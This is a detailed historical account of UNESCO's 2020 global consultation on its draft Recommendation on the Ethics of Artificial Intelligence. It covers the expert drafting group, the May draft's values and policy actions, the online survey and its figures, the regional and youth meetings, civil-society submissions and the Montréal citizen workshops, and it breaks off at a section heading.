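# The 2020 global consultation on UNESCO's draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

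## The May 2020 text and the plan for consulting on it

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding instrument of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, that sets out ethical values and principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and policies for governments to pursue. Drafting began in 2020, when 24 independent experts wrote a first text, dated 15 May (the May version). That summer UNESCO invited comments on it through an open online consultation, regional meetings and citizen workshops, nearly all of them online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. UNESCO counted more than 50,000 comments. The experts then rewrote the text, and UNESCO sent the new version, dated 7 September (the September draft), to its Member States, the governments that negotiate and adopt its instruments.

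### The mandate

Under UNESCO's rules of procedure, a recommendation is a text in which the General Conference, the organization's highest governing body, "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question". The Conference invites governments to apply those norms nationally, through legislation or other means that fit their constitutions. States do not ratify a recommendation as they would a treaty. In *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document from April, UNESCO said a recommendation is intended to influence national laws and practices. Governments would report, generally every four years, on the measures they had taken.

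The Recommendation's lack of legal force affected the later negotiations. In 2021 Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that a large majority of governments refused, partly because a non-binding text leaves each country's law in place.

The proposal for an AI instrument grew out of work by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of independent experts that advises UNESCO. In August 2018, COMEST was asked for a preliminary study of AI ethics. Its work informed a paper for UNESCO's Executive Board, which put the question on the General Conference's agenda, according to UNESCO's account, reprinted in *UNESCO AI Ethics Report* (2020). COMEST had concluded that no global instrument yet covered all the fields that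 bear on people-centred AI development, as ActuIA (2020) noted.

At its 40th session, in November 2019, the General Conference called a recommendation on AI ethics "timely and relevant" and invited the Director-General to submit a draft to its next session, in 2021 (40 C/Resolution 37). That left two years for drafting, consultation and negotiation between governments.

### The experts and their first meeting

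Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General, appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) in March 2020 to write the draft. She chose its 24 members for geographical balance across UNESCO's regions. They served as independent experts, and *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* (Burger, 2020) gives their term as 24 months. The group elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as its chair. She and another member, Luka Omladič, also sat on COMEST, the body whose study had led to the mandate.

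The members included researchers and people who had worked in policy. Leopold (2020), in *AI Ethics Panel Solicits Public Comments*, named Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Edson Prestes came from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. Amandeep Singh Gill of India had run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, as India Education Diary reported in *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) lists computer and information science, philosophy, law and engineering among the members' fields. It also counts 25 members from 25 countries, but UNESCO's figure is 24 members.

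Because of the pandemic, the group worked online. It drafted the text over about six weeks, from the end of March to the beginning of May, and held its first meeting from 20 to 24 April. UNESCO had prepared the working document of 10 April, with funding from Japan, to give members background, tables of principles from existing AI guidelines and a provisional outline of the text. The group remained free to decide on content and structure.

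In that document UNESCO advised the experts not to try to settle on an authoritative definition of AI. It told them that finding principles would be the easier part, since many guidelines already overlapped, and that the hard part would be making the principles clear enough to work in practice. UNESCO proposed three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It included the third because its review of existing AI guidelines had found that most gave the environment little or no attention.

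The experts kept all three values and added three more. Their text also outgrew the skeleton, which had 45 numbered paragraphs and slots for ten principles and five policy actions. The May version has 111 paragraphs, although UNESCO had hoped for something short and easy to communicate.

### What the May version contained

The May version, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), opens with a preamble and sections on scope and aims. The experts addressed it to states but also offered guidance to "AI actors", meaning anyone actively involved in researching, designing, developing, deploying or using AI systems. They followed the advice on definitions and gave only a working description of AI systems, as technologies that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

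The core of the text has three layers. Values are general ideals, principles spell the values out, and policy actions turn the principles into requests to governments. The six values are:

- human dignity, the intrinsic worth of each person;
- human rights and fundamental freedoms, with international human rights law as the standard;
- leaving no one behind, which covers bias, digital divides and the needs of disadvantaged groups and poorer countries;
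- living in harmony, the idea that every human belongs to a greater whole and that AI should not turn people against each other;
- trustworthiness, so that people have good reason to trust the technology;
- protection of the environment, including from the carbon emissions of AI systems themselves.

The draft lists twelve principles below the values, in two groups. Eight concern the interaction between humans and AI systems: human flourishing, proportionality, human oversight and determination, sustainability, diversity and inclusiveness, privacy, awareness and literacy, and multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance. The other four concern properties of the systems: fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and security, and responsibility and accountability. Computer Weekly, in *Unesco launches global consultation on AI ethics* (2020), reported eleven principles, but eleven is the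 number of policy actions.

Under the principle of proportionality in the experts' draft, the use of AI may not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. The AI method chosen should be desirable and proportional to the aim, should not infringe excessively on the document's values, and should suit the context. UNESCO presented the principle as new to AI ethics. Proportionality was already a familiar test in human rights law, so the new part was applying it to the choice of a technical method.

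The eleven policy actions take up more than half of the 111 paragraphs. The experts sorted them under five goals:

- ethical stewardship, with one action on diversity and inclusiveness;
- impact assessment, with actions on labour markets, on social and economic effects, and on culture and the environment;
- capacity building, through education and research in AI ethics;
- development and international cooperation;
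- governance, with actions on institutions, on the trustworthiness of systems, and on responsibility, accountability and privacy.

The last of these, Policy Action 11, turns proportionality into a procedure. Under it, governments should adopt rules requiring public authorities to assess the AI systems they buy, build or use. An authority would have to ask whether AI is appropriate in the part of the public sector concerned and, if so, which method to use. It would also set up oversight, including external review. UNESCO had put the same two questions to the experts in April and proposed a separate tool for such cases, an ethical impact assessment, which is a structured review of an AI system's likely effects on people, rights and the environment. The May version uses the phrase "ethical impact assessment" only once, in the goal on capacity building, and Policy Action 11 refers to impact assessments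 in general.

The requests to states vary in strength. The experts wrote that states "should require" AI actors to disclose and combat cultural and social stereotyping in their systems. States "are encouraged to consider" a certification scheme for AI systems, similar to that for medical devices, provided it does not hinder innovation or overload small firms with paperwork. They also "should consider" an international legal framework for AI. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who ran the algorithm-auditing firm Eticas, nonetheless told Computer Weekly that companies adopting AI early would find practical steps in the draft, even though its main audience was policy-makers.

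After the policy actions come sections on monitoring, on applying and promoting the Recommendation, and on how to read it as a whole.

### The plan for the consultation

UNESCO intended from the start to consult before governments negotiated. In April it told the experts that broad consultation would help make the drafting "inclusive, multicultural, pluralistic and multi-stakeholder shaped". When the online consultation opened, Azoulay similarly said that as many people as possible should take part so that "voices from around the world can be heard during the drafting process", in the words of UNESCO's press release (2020).

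An outside paper, *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, also supports this order of work. It argues that experts and the wider public may each underestimate the harm of failing to cooperate on commitments that matter to the other, so a drafting body does better to hear both.

UNESCO's *Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020) lists the plan's three components. The first was a public online consultation, a survey in English or French open to anyone. UNESCO invited civil society, decision-makers, companies, scientists, the media and the general public to respond. The second was a set of regional and subregional meetings, co-organized with host countries or institutions. The third was a set of workshops that partner organizations would run, including citizen workshops led from Montréal by the Université de Montréal's Algora Lab and the AI institute Mila. Separately, UNESCO sought a joint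 comment from the UN system through the High-Level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), which coordinates programmes across UN bodies.

All of these comments went to the AHEG, which was to revise the text before governments saw it. Governments would then negotiate and decide on the final text. A point from the public could reach the negotiations only if the experts took it up or a government raised it independently. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, welcomed the breadth of the consultation but warned of "a long path" from consultation to action by states.

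Because of COVID-19, the whole plan moved online, and the regional meetings were held by video. The HLCP had meant to discuss AI ethics at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 April. It cancelled that session and discussed the subject online at the end of July, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). UNESCO credited partners around the world with helping it to run the consultation under these conditions. Its April timetable had included national, regional and global consultations and an online one, but did not mention citizen workshops.

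| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| March | Azoulay appoints the AHEG |
| 10 April | UNESCO issues the working document |
| 20–24 April | The AHEG holds its first meeting, online |
| 15 May | Date of the May version |
| Late June | The consultation begins |
| 15 July | UNESCO launches the public online consultation |
| 29 July | The HLCP discusses its joint comment |
| 31 July | Deadline for online comments |
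| 10–11 August | Experts from the Arab region hold their consultation |
| 31 August–4 September | The AHEG meets to revise the text |
| 7 September | Date of the September draft |

In April UNESCO had allowed three months for consultation, from May to July. By 15 May the plan was June and July, and most of the activity took place between late June and early August. The deadline for the online consultation was just over two weeks after its launch. The revision meeting still took place in the week UNESCO had tentatively set in April, and the September draft is dated three days after that meeting closed. There was little room to postpone the handover because governments still had to comment on the text and negotiate it before the General Conference in November 2021, so the delay reduced the time for consultation.

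## The online consultation and the regional, youth and UN meetings

### The online form

The earliest recorded opening date for the online consultation is 15 July 2020, when UNESCO announced in a press release that it was launching the consultation "today". Official accounts give an earlier start because they cover the whole process, including sessions for young people that UNESCO's offices in the Arab region held a week before the online launch. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) dates the process from June to August, and in its notice of the experts' second meeting UNESCO put it between the end of June and the beginning of August.

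UNESCO hosted the form on its survey website in English and French, and other organizations shared the link. One was RedCLARA, a Latin American research network, whose notice *Until July 31* (2020) went to a region where most people speak neither language at home. Spanish speakers could read the draft in translation, but the Spanish copy from UNESCO (2020) is dated 7 May, eight days before the English text used for the consultation, so the two may differ in places.

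In the call for responses that ActuIA republished, UNESCO asked for feedback on the draft and for views on how AI could benefit or harm society. The call did not include the questions, so it is unclear whether respondents went through the 111 paragraphs one at a time or gave general answers, which affects how to read the totals.

Both individuals and organizations used the form, so a single response could be one person's view or an international agency's position. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), UN bodies used it to send their own more specific comments.

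### How many people responded

UNESCO published two figures for the number of online responses. A news item from early September 2020 gave over 600 submissions, and the cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, gave more than 800 responses. Both gave a total of about 50,000 comments.

Both figures could be correct, since 800 is also over 600, but UNESCO is unlikely to have reported 600 responses if it had already counted 800. It may have added late responses, or ones that arrived by other routes, between the two counts. The number of comments should then have risen too, but it stayed at 50,000. Even if only half of those comments had come through the form, 600 submissions would have contained about 40 each, and 200 more would have added about 8,000. Either 50,000 was a loose figure from the start, or UNESCO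 changed how it counted responses without receiving much new material.

The 50,000 comments also include those from the meetings and workshops. UNESCO counted more than 500 participants in the regional meetings and about 500 in the workshops that partners ran. With the 800 online responses, that makes roughly 1,800 contributions, averaging about 28 comments each. This average is high, given that the UN system's joint comment, which a dozen bodies drafted, has 29 numbered points and the civil-society submissions described below make far fewer. It is easier to explain if UNESCO counted every answer on the form as a comment, but the cover page does not define the term. The 50,000 total gives some idea of the experts' workload, at about 450 comments for each paragraph of the May version, but it is a poor guide to how many people took part.

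There is also little information on who the respondents were. Neither the September draft nor UNESCO's notice of the experts' second meeting breaks the responses down by region or type of respondent, and no breakdown has been found elsewhere. In the preamble to the May version, the experts wrote that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". Without a breakdown, it is unclear whether the online consultation represented them any better.

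### The regional meetings

The regional meetings were UNESCO's main way of hearing from every part of the world. Eleven were held, including subregional ones, with an average attendance of about 45. The available records cover only some of the meetings and consist largely of programmes, opening speeches and participants' notes.

The Republic of Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific meeting on 23 and 24 July. More than 100 people from over 20 countries took part, about a fifth of the total for all eleven meetings. They came from government agencies, research universities and scientific institutes, according to ISSAI's *UNESCO Hosts Session on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). ISSAI, an AI research institute at Nazarbayev University, represented Kazakhstan and published a list of the points it made:

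- the draft did not fully reflect the range of decision-making found in autonomous systems;
- such systems may decide in ways that people cannot discern or explain, which makes it harder to assign responsibility;
- AI can amplify social divisions unintentionally, as recommendation tools on social media have done;
- growing dependence on AI may erode human skills and affect people's state of mind;
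- UNESCO should collect national and organizational statements on AI ethics and share them with governments.

ISSAI offered its own ethical principles as an example for this collection. Its list of comments is the fullest record from any of the regional meetings, but it gives only one delegation's views. The experts' revision did not help with ISSAI's first point. In May they described AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", and in September they changed this to "some aspects of autonomy", which gives less information about the range.

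The meeting for the European states in UNESCO's Group II ran from 27 to 29 July. This electoral group has 23 members, including Albania, Estonia, Russia and Azerbaijan. The hosts were Slovenia's education ministry, its national commission for UNESCO and the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a UNESCO-affiliated institute in Ljubljana. According to the programme on IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* page, Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, would explain the process on the first day, and members of the AHEG would present the draft and take questions. On the second day, three working groups would examine the text for two hours, and their moderators and rapporteurs would then write up the results in closed session. The groups would report to all participants on the third day.

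Five of the 24 drafters were on the programme, including the chair, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, so participants could put their objections directly to people who would revise the text. One of the five, Luka Omladič, was also listed for a working group that was to examine the draft. Another group included Gregor Strojin, who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI. Several of the others listed worked at universities in France and Britain, outside Group II.

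The organizers wanted a recommendation that reflected different cultural values and addressed regional concerns, but the programme cannot show which concerns participants raised. The programme also included a presentation of the online survey on 27 July, four days before the survey closed.

The Arab regional meeting took place on 10 and 11 August, after the online deadline. Egypt's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology hosted it, and more than 30 experts from different disciplines attended. India Education Diary's *The draft text of the UNESCO Recommendation*, a reprint of a UNESCO item, concentrates on the officials' opening speeches and does not mention any changes that the experts asked for. Ghaith Fariz, who directed UNESCO's science bureau for the Arab states, argued that the technological gap between some Arab countries and the rest of the world made the Recommendation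 more important for the region, and that AI offered Arab countries a chance to "leapfrog" ahead in science. He presented the text as a complement to a charter on the ethics of science and technology that the Arab League had already adopted. Egypt's minister, Amr Talaat, described his country's national AI strategy and its plans to train civil servants, and praised UNESCO for involving all regions on an equal footing.

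UNESCO also held a Caribbean consultation as part of its AI initiative for that region, which it later said was meant to reflect the views of the Caribbean's small island states. In April, UNESCO had also planned national consultations, but its September summary of the process lists none, and no record of one has turned up. Some of the partners' workshops may have served the same purpose.

The hosts helped pass on the comments. According to its *AI and Ethics* page, IRCAI wrote the report on its own meeting and helped synthesize the feedback from the others. The experts had 50,000 comments and a five-day meeting in which to revise the draft, so they must have relied heavily on such summaries.

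### The Arab youth sessions

UNESCO's Cairo office, with the Beirut and Rabat offices, also held a separate consultation for people aged 15 to 24 in the Arab region. It consisted of three online sessions, on 7, 8 and 9 July, and more than 60 people attended. The sessions were in Arabic, English and French, so they let Arabic speakers comment in their own language, which the online form did not. India Education Diary reported that UNESCO consulted young people because they are among the main users and developers of AI and among those it will affect.

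The report on the sessions does not record what the participants asked for, so their influence is hard to trace. In September the experts added a paragraph asking governments to involve children and young people in debates and decisions about AI, but the idea may have come from the UN system's joint comment, which had also called for young people to have a say in AI policy.

### The UN meeting

On 29 July, as the Group II meeting was finishing, UNESCO hosted the online session of the HLCP, the UN's coordinating committee. Guy Ryder, head of the International Labour Organization, chaired it and Ramos moderated. *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*, written by UNESCO and published in India Education Diary, reported that representatives of 37 UN entities attended, along with members of Young UN and Young UNESCO, who spoke for younger staff. According to this account, all the entities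 expressed support for the Recommendation. They agreed to send their collective comments to the chair of the AHEG and discussed what UN bodies could do about AI ethics, separately or together.

A smaller group wrote the comment. According to the page for the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*, UNESCO led the group, whose twelve members included the UN's human rights office, its children's fund and the International Telecommunication Union. UNESCO was thus in charge of the draft, moderated the discussion of it and led the writing of the response. The comment still criticised the draft, asking for a narrower scope, clearer concepts and fewer policy actions. It is dated 26 August, five days before the experts met to revise the text.

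### Two civil-society submissions

Most of the comments are not public, but some organizations published theirs. Two made requests specific enough to check against the September draft. A match does not prove that a submission caused the change, because others may have asked for the same thing.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a London-based group that works on human rights and digital policy, wanted the Recommendation to be based more firmly on human rights. In the summary it published on 13 August, GPD (2020) asked UNESCO to remove the terms "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life" from the May version because it considered them subjective and without a clear international definition. It also asked for a new principle, "human rights respecting", to make respect for human rights an explicit foundation for the policy actions.

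The experts removed only "moral values". In May they had wanted AI research "anchored in moral values and ethical reflection"; in September they referred to human rights, values and principles, and "moral and ethical reflection". They kept "quality of life" and still let individuals and groups define it, but added the condition that it involve no violation of human rights. They also kept "fairness" as the name of a principle, expanded it to cover non-discrimination, and explained it as sharing the benefits of AI locally, nationally and internationally. This partly supplies the definition that GPD had found missing, but it is UNESCO's own and has no basis in existing law.

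The experts did not add the new principle either. Human rights remained a value, now combined with human dignity, but the wording became stronger. In the May draft, AI systems "should be" consistent with human rights law, while in the September draft governments, companies and others "must respect" human rights instruments. The section on scope may help explain the mixed result, because the experts wrote there that they did not equate ethics with law or human rights and treated it as a basis for judging AI technologies. On that view, a text on ethics can use terms that human rights law does not define. GPD was concerned that governments could interpret such terms as they liked.

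GPD also proposed five policy recommendations, with these results:

| GPD's request | September draft |
|---|---|
| Include the human rights impacts of AI in any AI training, at different levels of education | Mostly met. Learning about AI's impact should include human rights, under the principle of awareness and literacy. The paragraph on AI ethics curricula does not mention them. |
| Have applicants for state research funding explain how their work respects human rights, and make this a key factor in funding decisions | Not met. Governments should require researchers to include ethical considerations in their work, but the draft sets no such condition for grants. |
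| Allow individuals to challenge decisions made by AI systems | Partly met. People may request an explanation, and there should be a possible remedy for unfair or discriminatory decisions. There is no general right to challenge a decision. |
| Have companies provide remedies in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, especially Principle 31, on effective complaint procedures | Partly met. The May version asked governments to encourage company remedies, and the September draft makes them part of enforcement. The paragraph does not cite the Guiding Principles. |
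| Ensure that states have data protection laws in line with international standards, and enforce them | Largely met. The May version already asked for privacy legislation. The September draft adds details on individuals' rights, safeguards and independent oversight. |

Open Net, a South Korean group that campaigns for internet freedom, concentrated on privacy. It sent its *Comments on the first version of a draft text of a Recommendation* (2020) to the secretariat of the Asia-Pacific meeting and published them on 24 August. The group first asked for the preamble to cite more of the international framework on privacy, such as General Assembly resolution 68/167 of 2013, on privacy in the digital age, and a 2017 UN Human Rights Council text on the same subject. It also suggested citing data protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because these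 already govern how AI systems may process personal data.

The September preamble cites none of these. Part of the request was less pressing because the May version already cited a newer Human Rights Council resolution on privacy, from 2019, and the experts kept it. They also added the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects privacy. The omission of data protection law is more significant, because Open Net had argued that binding rules for AI already existed in this area, and a government would not learn this from the preamble. Some of the content did enter the text, including the requirement of a valid legal basis for processing personal data, which Open Net had mentioned as a feature of the GDPR.

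Open Net's second request was a separate policy action on privacy, which the May version had covered in Policy Action 11 with responsibility and accountability. The experts partly met this request by moving privacy to a new policy area on data. Three of its seven paragraphs deal mainly with privacy and personal data, and the others cover topics such as data quality, open data and data sharing.

Open Net's last request was to delete "the right to be forgotten", which the May version had listed among individuals' rights over their data. Open Net argued that this right concerns information that is already public, so it does not protect privacy. It said that people had restricted free expression by abusing the right, and that the right would leave less true information to counter disinformation. It added that in countries still developing their democracies, the right could shield those responsible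 for injustices under colonial rule or dictatorship.

The experts removed the phrase "right to be forgotten" from the September draft, as Open Net had asked, but replaced it with a right to have personal data erased, which they mentioned twice. Open Net had also asked UNESCO to cite the GDPR, which treats the two as names for the same right. One of the two passages limits erasure to personal data "in AI systems", which might exclude a newspaper archive, for example. The other has no such limit, and neither makes an exception for information of public interest. Open Net's objection also applies to the new wording.

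## The citizen workshops run from Montréal

Participants in the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics (ODAI) met by video to discuss passages of the May version and tried to agree on what was wrong with them, whereas UNESCO's online survey collected opinions that respondents already held.

### Why add deliberation

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the guide for participants by Dilhac, Mai, Mörch and colleagues, distinguishes three ways of involving citizens. Consultation gathers opinions that people have already formed. Deliberation is an exchange of arguments aimed at a collective decision, and it can change what participants want. It need not end in consensus, because a group can also identify where its members disagree and why. In co-construction, citizens take part in the whole process, from the first ideas onwards.

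In the guide they wrote before the workshops, the organizers argued that AI affects everyone and that no one can measure all its effects, so scientists' knowledge has to be combined with that of citizens and users. They also thought deliberation would give decisions a legitimacy that experts' decisions often lack. Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues (2021) later noted in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* that AI guidelines around the world share many principles but interpret them differently. Most people will endorse fairness, for example, without agreeing on what it requires of a school or a hospital. The organizers expected discussion of concrete cases to reveal these differences. According to them, UNESCO wanted to hear a range of opinion from outside the expert group.

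The workshops followed the model of the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a list of ten principles from 2018. More than 500 people had contributed to the declaration through workshops initiated by the Université de Montréal.

### Organizers, funding and scale

Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory, coordinated the ODAI with Mila. Québec's government gave Mila $65,000 for the work, with $35,000 from its ministry of international relations and $30,000 from its research fund, according to Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* (2020). The Canadian government and Mila also contributed. Nadine Girault, Québec's minister of international relations, said UNESCO's choice of the two Montréal organizations reflected the city's new status as a hub for AI ethics, so the province had its own interest in the project.

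In early July, the organizers planned about 60 workshops in 25 countries and five languages, with more than 500 citizens. They held 48, with 611 participants from 54 countries. The country figures may not be comparable, since the first is for where workshops would be held and the second is for where participants came from. Some workshops must have included people from more than one country, since there were more countries than workshops.

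The events took two forms, a deliberative workshop and a shorter session that the organizers called a *délibinaire*, part deliberation and part webinar:

| | Deliberative workshop | Délibinaire |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 37 | 11 |
| Participants | 287 | 324 |
| Average attendance | About 8 | About 29 |
| Length | 2 hours 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Purpose | Assess provisions in detail and propose new wording | Hear from more people and collect more quantitative data |

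The délibinaires let the organizers exceed their participation target, but Noiseau and colleagues acknowledged that this format was not full deliberation. It left less time for argument, and participants could state their views without having to reconsider them or reach a common decision. The longer workshops drew 287 people, fewer than half the total.

UNESCO's lower figure of about 500 workshop participants may be an early estimate or the planned number. Mila's July announcement said UNESCO hoped to consult more than 50,000 people across the whole consultation. UNESCO eventually counted that many comments rather than people.

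### How a workshop ran

The organizers had about a month to reach people around the world, so they relied on local facilitators, whom they found through academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks. Each facilitator recruited participants, led the discussion and wrote a summary for the Montréal team. The organizers expected local people to do this better because they spoke the participants' language and knew their customs. The Montréal team trained each facilitator individually in six skills, from the basics of AI to leading a discussion, and two team members were available to help with questions and logistics. The facilitators' guide, also titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, allowed one hour for the training and two and a half hours for reading the materials.

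Each facilitator was to find eight to ten people, with equal numbers of men and women, some participants aged 18 to 35, members of marginalized communities, and people from fields such as education, care and industry. The facilitator had to remain neutral and keep to a timetable:

1. Introductions (15 minutes).
2. A scenario about AI in daily life, from which the group identified values and picked three priority ethical issues (30 minutes).
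3. An assessment of the related provisions of the May version (30 minutes).
4. A closer discussion of the same provisions, in which participants could criticise, amend or completely rewrite them (60 minutes).
5. A summary by the facilitator (10 minutes).

Two ten-minute breaks made up the rest of the time.

The organizers divided the May version into seven themes: access to data, diversity and inclusion, education, the environment, trust, responsibility, and accountability. For each theme, they gave facilitators a sheet of background information and questions. They also wrote six illustrated scenarios. *Pensar la intel·ligència artificial responsable* (Dilhac, Mai, Mörch and colleagues, 2020), the Catalan edition of the participants' guide, presents them as starting points with no correct answer. In one, a company uses an algorithm to make its hiring less biased, but the algorithm has learned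 from past hires and selects only men for interviews. In another, a hospital turns away a delivery worker with an injured ankle because a pandemic app rates him as an infection risk.

In the third step, participants judged whether each provision was relevant (suited to the scenario), sufficient, and applicable (possible to put into practice). Noiseau and colleagues define a sufficient provision as one that answers the main ethical questions in the scenario, but the definition given to participants in the facilitators' script was "proportionate". A provision can be proportionate to a problem and still leave important questions open, so participants may have understood sufficiency differently from Noiseau and colleagues.

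For each test, participants had a choice of three ratings, such as "relevant", "not very relevant" and "irrelevant". They spent five minutes making their own judgements, explained them to the others, and then chose one rating per test as a group.

### An example: education

In the education scenario, a school tries out a program that teaches English without a teacher. Pupils still go to the classroom, where each wears a headset that records what they say and write. The program builds a detailed profile of every pupil and uses it to adapt group activities and set individual homework. The same data count towards the final assessment and the decision on whether a pupil moves up a class.

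The theme sheet, *Topical Summary 2*, lists possible benefits of such systems, including lessons at each pupil's own pace and better access for pupils with disabilities and pupils in rural areas without teachers. The risks it lists are unequal access to equipment, the collection of sensitive data, and the loss of social relationships between pupils and teachers.

The sheet quotes three provisions of the May version in full or nearly so, and raises questions about each:

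- Governments should encourage research on AI in teaching and assess its effects on students and teachers. Under what conditions is AI in education desirable, and should it cover all subjects?
- Individuals should keep access to their data and have a "right to be forgotten". Should a system remember only a pupil's general results, or everything it recorded from day to day?
- Governments should consider certifying AI systems. Who should help to develop the certificates, and should citizens oversee them?

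It also refers to provisions on skills, impact assessment and legal responsibility. One question was who would be responsible if a pupil challenged a grade the system had given.

Deliberation could add to a survey by giving people a definite case, in this example a pupil's record, against which to test a data right. But participants had little time. Rating only the three quoted provisions meant making nine judgements in five minutes, and the group then had 25 minutes to hear everyone's reasons and agree.

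Other sessions used the same approach. On 28 July, a Canadian workshop discussed the May version's paragraph on reducing AI's environmental impact, as announced in Sustainability in the Digital Age's *UNESCO is requesting a citizen deliberation on AI* (2020).

### Who took part

Women made up 49% of participants and men 51%. The other figures on participants are less certain because they come from a survey taken after the workshops. Noiseau and colleagues do not report how many people answered it, and those who did may differ from those who did not. Among respondents, 65% were aged 18 to 34, none were aged 65 to 74, and 41% identified with a marginalized group. 73% had a university degree, far above the share in the world's population. People without an internet connection could not take part in the workshops.

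The organizers wanted to collect arguments and see where these converged, and did not seek a representative sample. Such a sample can reveal a real problem that the drafters had missed, even if only one group noticed it, but not how many people share a concern or what a country thinks. The 611 participants came from 54 countries, an average of about 11 per country.

Noiseau and colleagues report that several common positions emerged regardless of culture, and that this pattern was clearer in countries with several workshops, where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. The agreement may therefore reflect how participants were recruited as much as values shared across cultures. Participants in the délibinaires, for example, generally came from the networks of partner organizations, which may have brought in people with similar backgrounds.

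### Separate workshops and the Indigenous participants' criticism

Noiseau and colleagues also discuss the broader objection that deliberation favours people who argue in general, impartial terms over those who speak from experience, and can push out anyone unwilling to compromise. They cite a consultation on nanotechnology whose organizers excluded a participant for rejecting the technology outright and not listening to opposing arguments.

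To reduce these risks, the Montréal team held two workshops for women, which were also open to non-binary people, and others for young people. It supported a workshop for participants from the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people in Canada, and held another for Indigenous people from several countries. Facilitators were to report any positions the group could not reconcile, but most workshops reached agreement.

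The education charity Kids Code Jeunesse hosted a workshop where young Canadians discussed AI and the environment. Their proposals included climate and land justice for First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities, according to the charity's *KCJ hosts UNESCO Youth Open Dialogue on AI Ethics*. In September the experts added that AI systems for environmental purposes should involve local and Indigenous communities throughout their life cycle, but this addition does not mention land.

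The strongest criticism of the consultation came from the international Indigenous workshop on 11 August 2020 (the organizers' article misdates it to 2019). Participants called the inclusion of Indigenous people tokenistic. They thought UNESCO had already fixed the agenda and the outcome, and they objected to being consulted so late. They asked UNESCO to include Indigenous peoples genuinely and from the start.

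The organizers largely accepted this. As far as they knew, UNESCO had not previously consulted Indigenous peoples specifically, and the experts had written the text without asking for their views. The team said it had tried to include very critical opinions in its report, and that with more time it could have held more separate workshops. It also suggested that the tight deadline had affected how participants saw the process, since they probably knew the report was due soon afterwards.

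The dates support the participants' complaint. Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020) gives 10 August as the last day of the workshops, so the Indigenous session was held a day after the official end and less than three weeks before the experts met to revise the text. The participants wanted something close to co-construction as the organizers' own guide defines it. Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* later described the ODAI as using a co-construction method, but the experts had finished the May version before the workshops began.

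In the revision, the experts added references to Indigenous languages and knowledge, and to Indigenous communities' participation in monitoring. However, they cut a list of groups that governments should include in AI governance, and Indigenous communities had come first on that list.

### The influence that the organizers claim

Noiseau and colleagues wrote that the ODAI had actively contributed to the September draft through its report to UNESCO. They highlighted five points that participants had stressed, without citing paragraphs. The two drafts support four of the points fairly well and the fifth weakly.

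The clearest match is on the emotional and relational effects of AI. In the September draft, UNESCO's experts called emotional and social aspects "vital" in relationships between students and teachers. They also wanted those involved in health-care AI to consider patients' relationships with family and staff. The May version had little on this beyond teaching empathy and studying people's long-term interaction with AI. But participants may not have been the first to raise the point, because the organizers' education sheet already listed the loss of relationships as a risk.

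The organizers also pointed to new recommendations on information and communication. In May, the experts had covered journalism and disinformation mainly in the section on scope. In September, they asked governments to promote the accountable use of AI against hate speech and disinformation, and to ensure that the media could report effectively on AI. Communication is one of UNESCO's main fields, so other commenters could easily have noticed the same gap.

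The May version already addressed international inequalities of power by asking governments to prevent monopolies. The experts added that poorer countries are more vulnerable to exploitation by large technology companies, and that the most technologically advanced countries have an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced.

The experts' additions also support the organizers' point about local context. The experts added a method for assessing how ready each country is to apply the Recommendation, and asked governments to help local authorities make their own rules. Most of these additions concern differences between states, though the experts also called for communities to have AI systems in the languages of their choice.

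The weak match is on intersectionality, the idea that forms of discrimination combine. A system might fail older migrant women, for example, in ways that separate checks for age, origin and gender would miss. The September draft has longer lists of protected characteristics, but it does not contain the term or a call for checks on combinations of them. The closest passage is a warning about the "compounding negative effect" of technological divides on gender equality.

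As with the civil-society submissions, these matches do not prove influence. The experts did receive material from the ODAI. At the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, the speaker presenting UNESCO's draft mentioned "some inputs" from the workshops with Mila, according to IGF's *OF21 Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). But the ODAI's report was not due until the end of August, just as the experts began their revision meeting.

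## How the expert group rewrote the text

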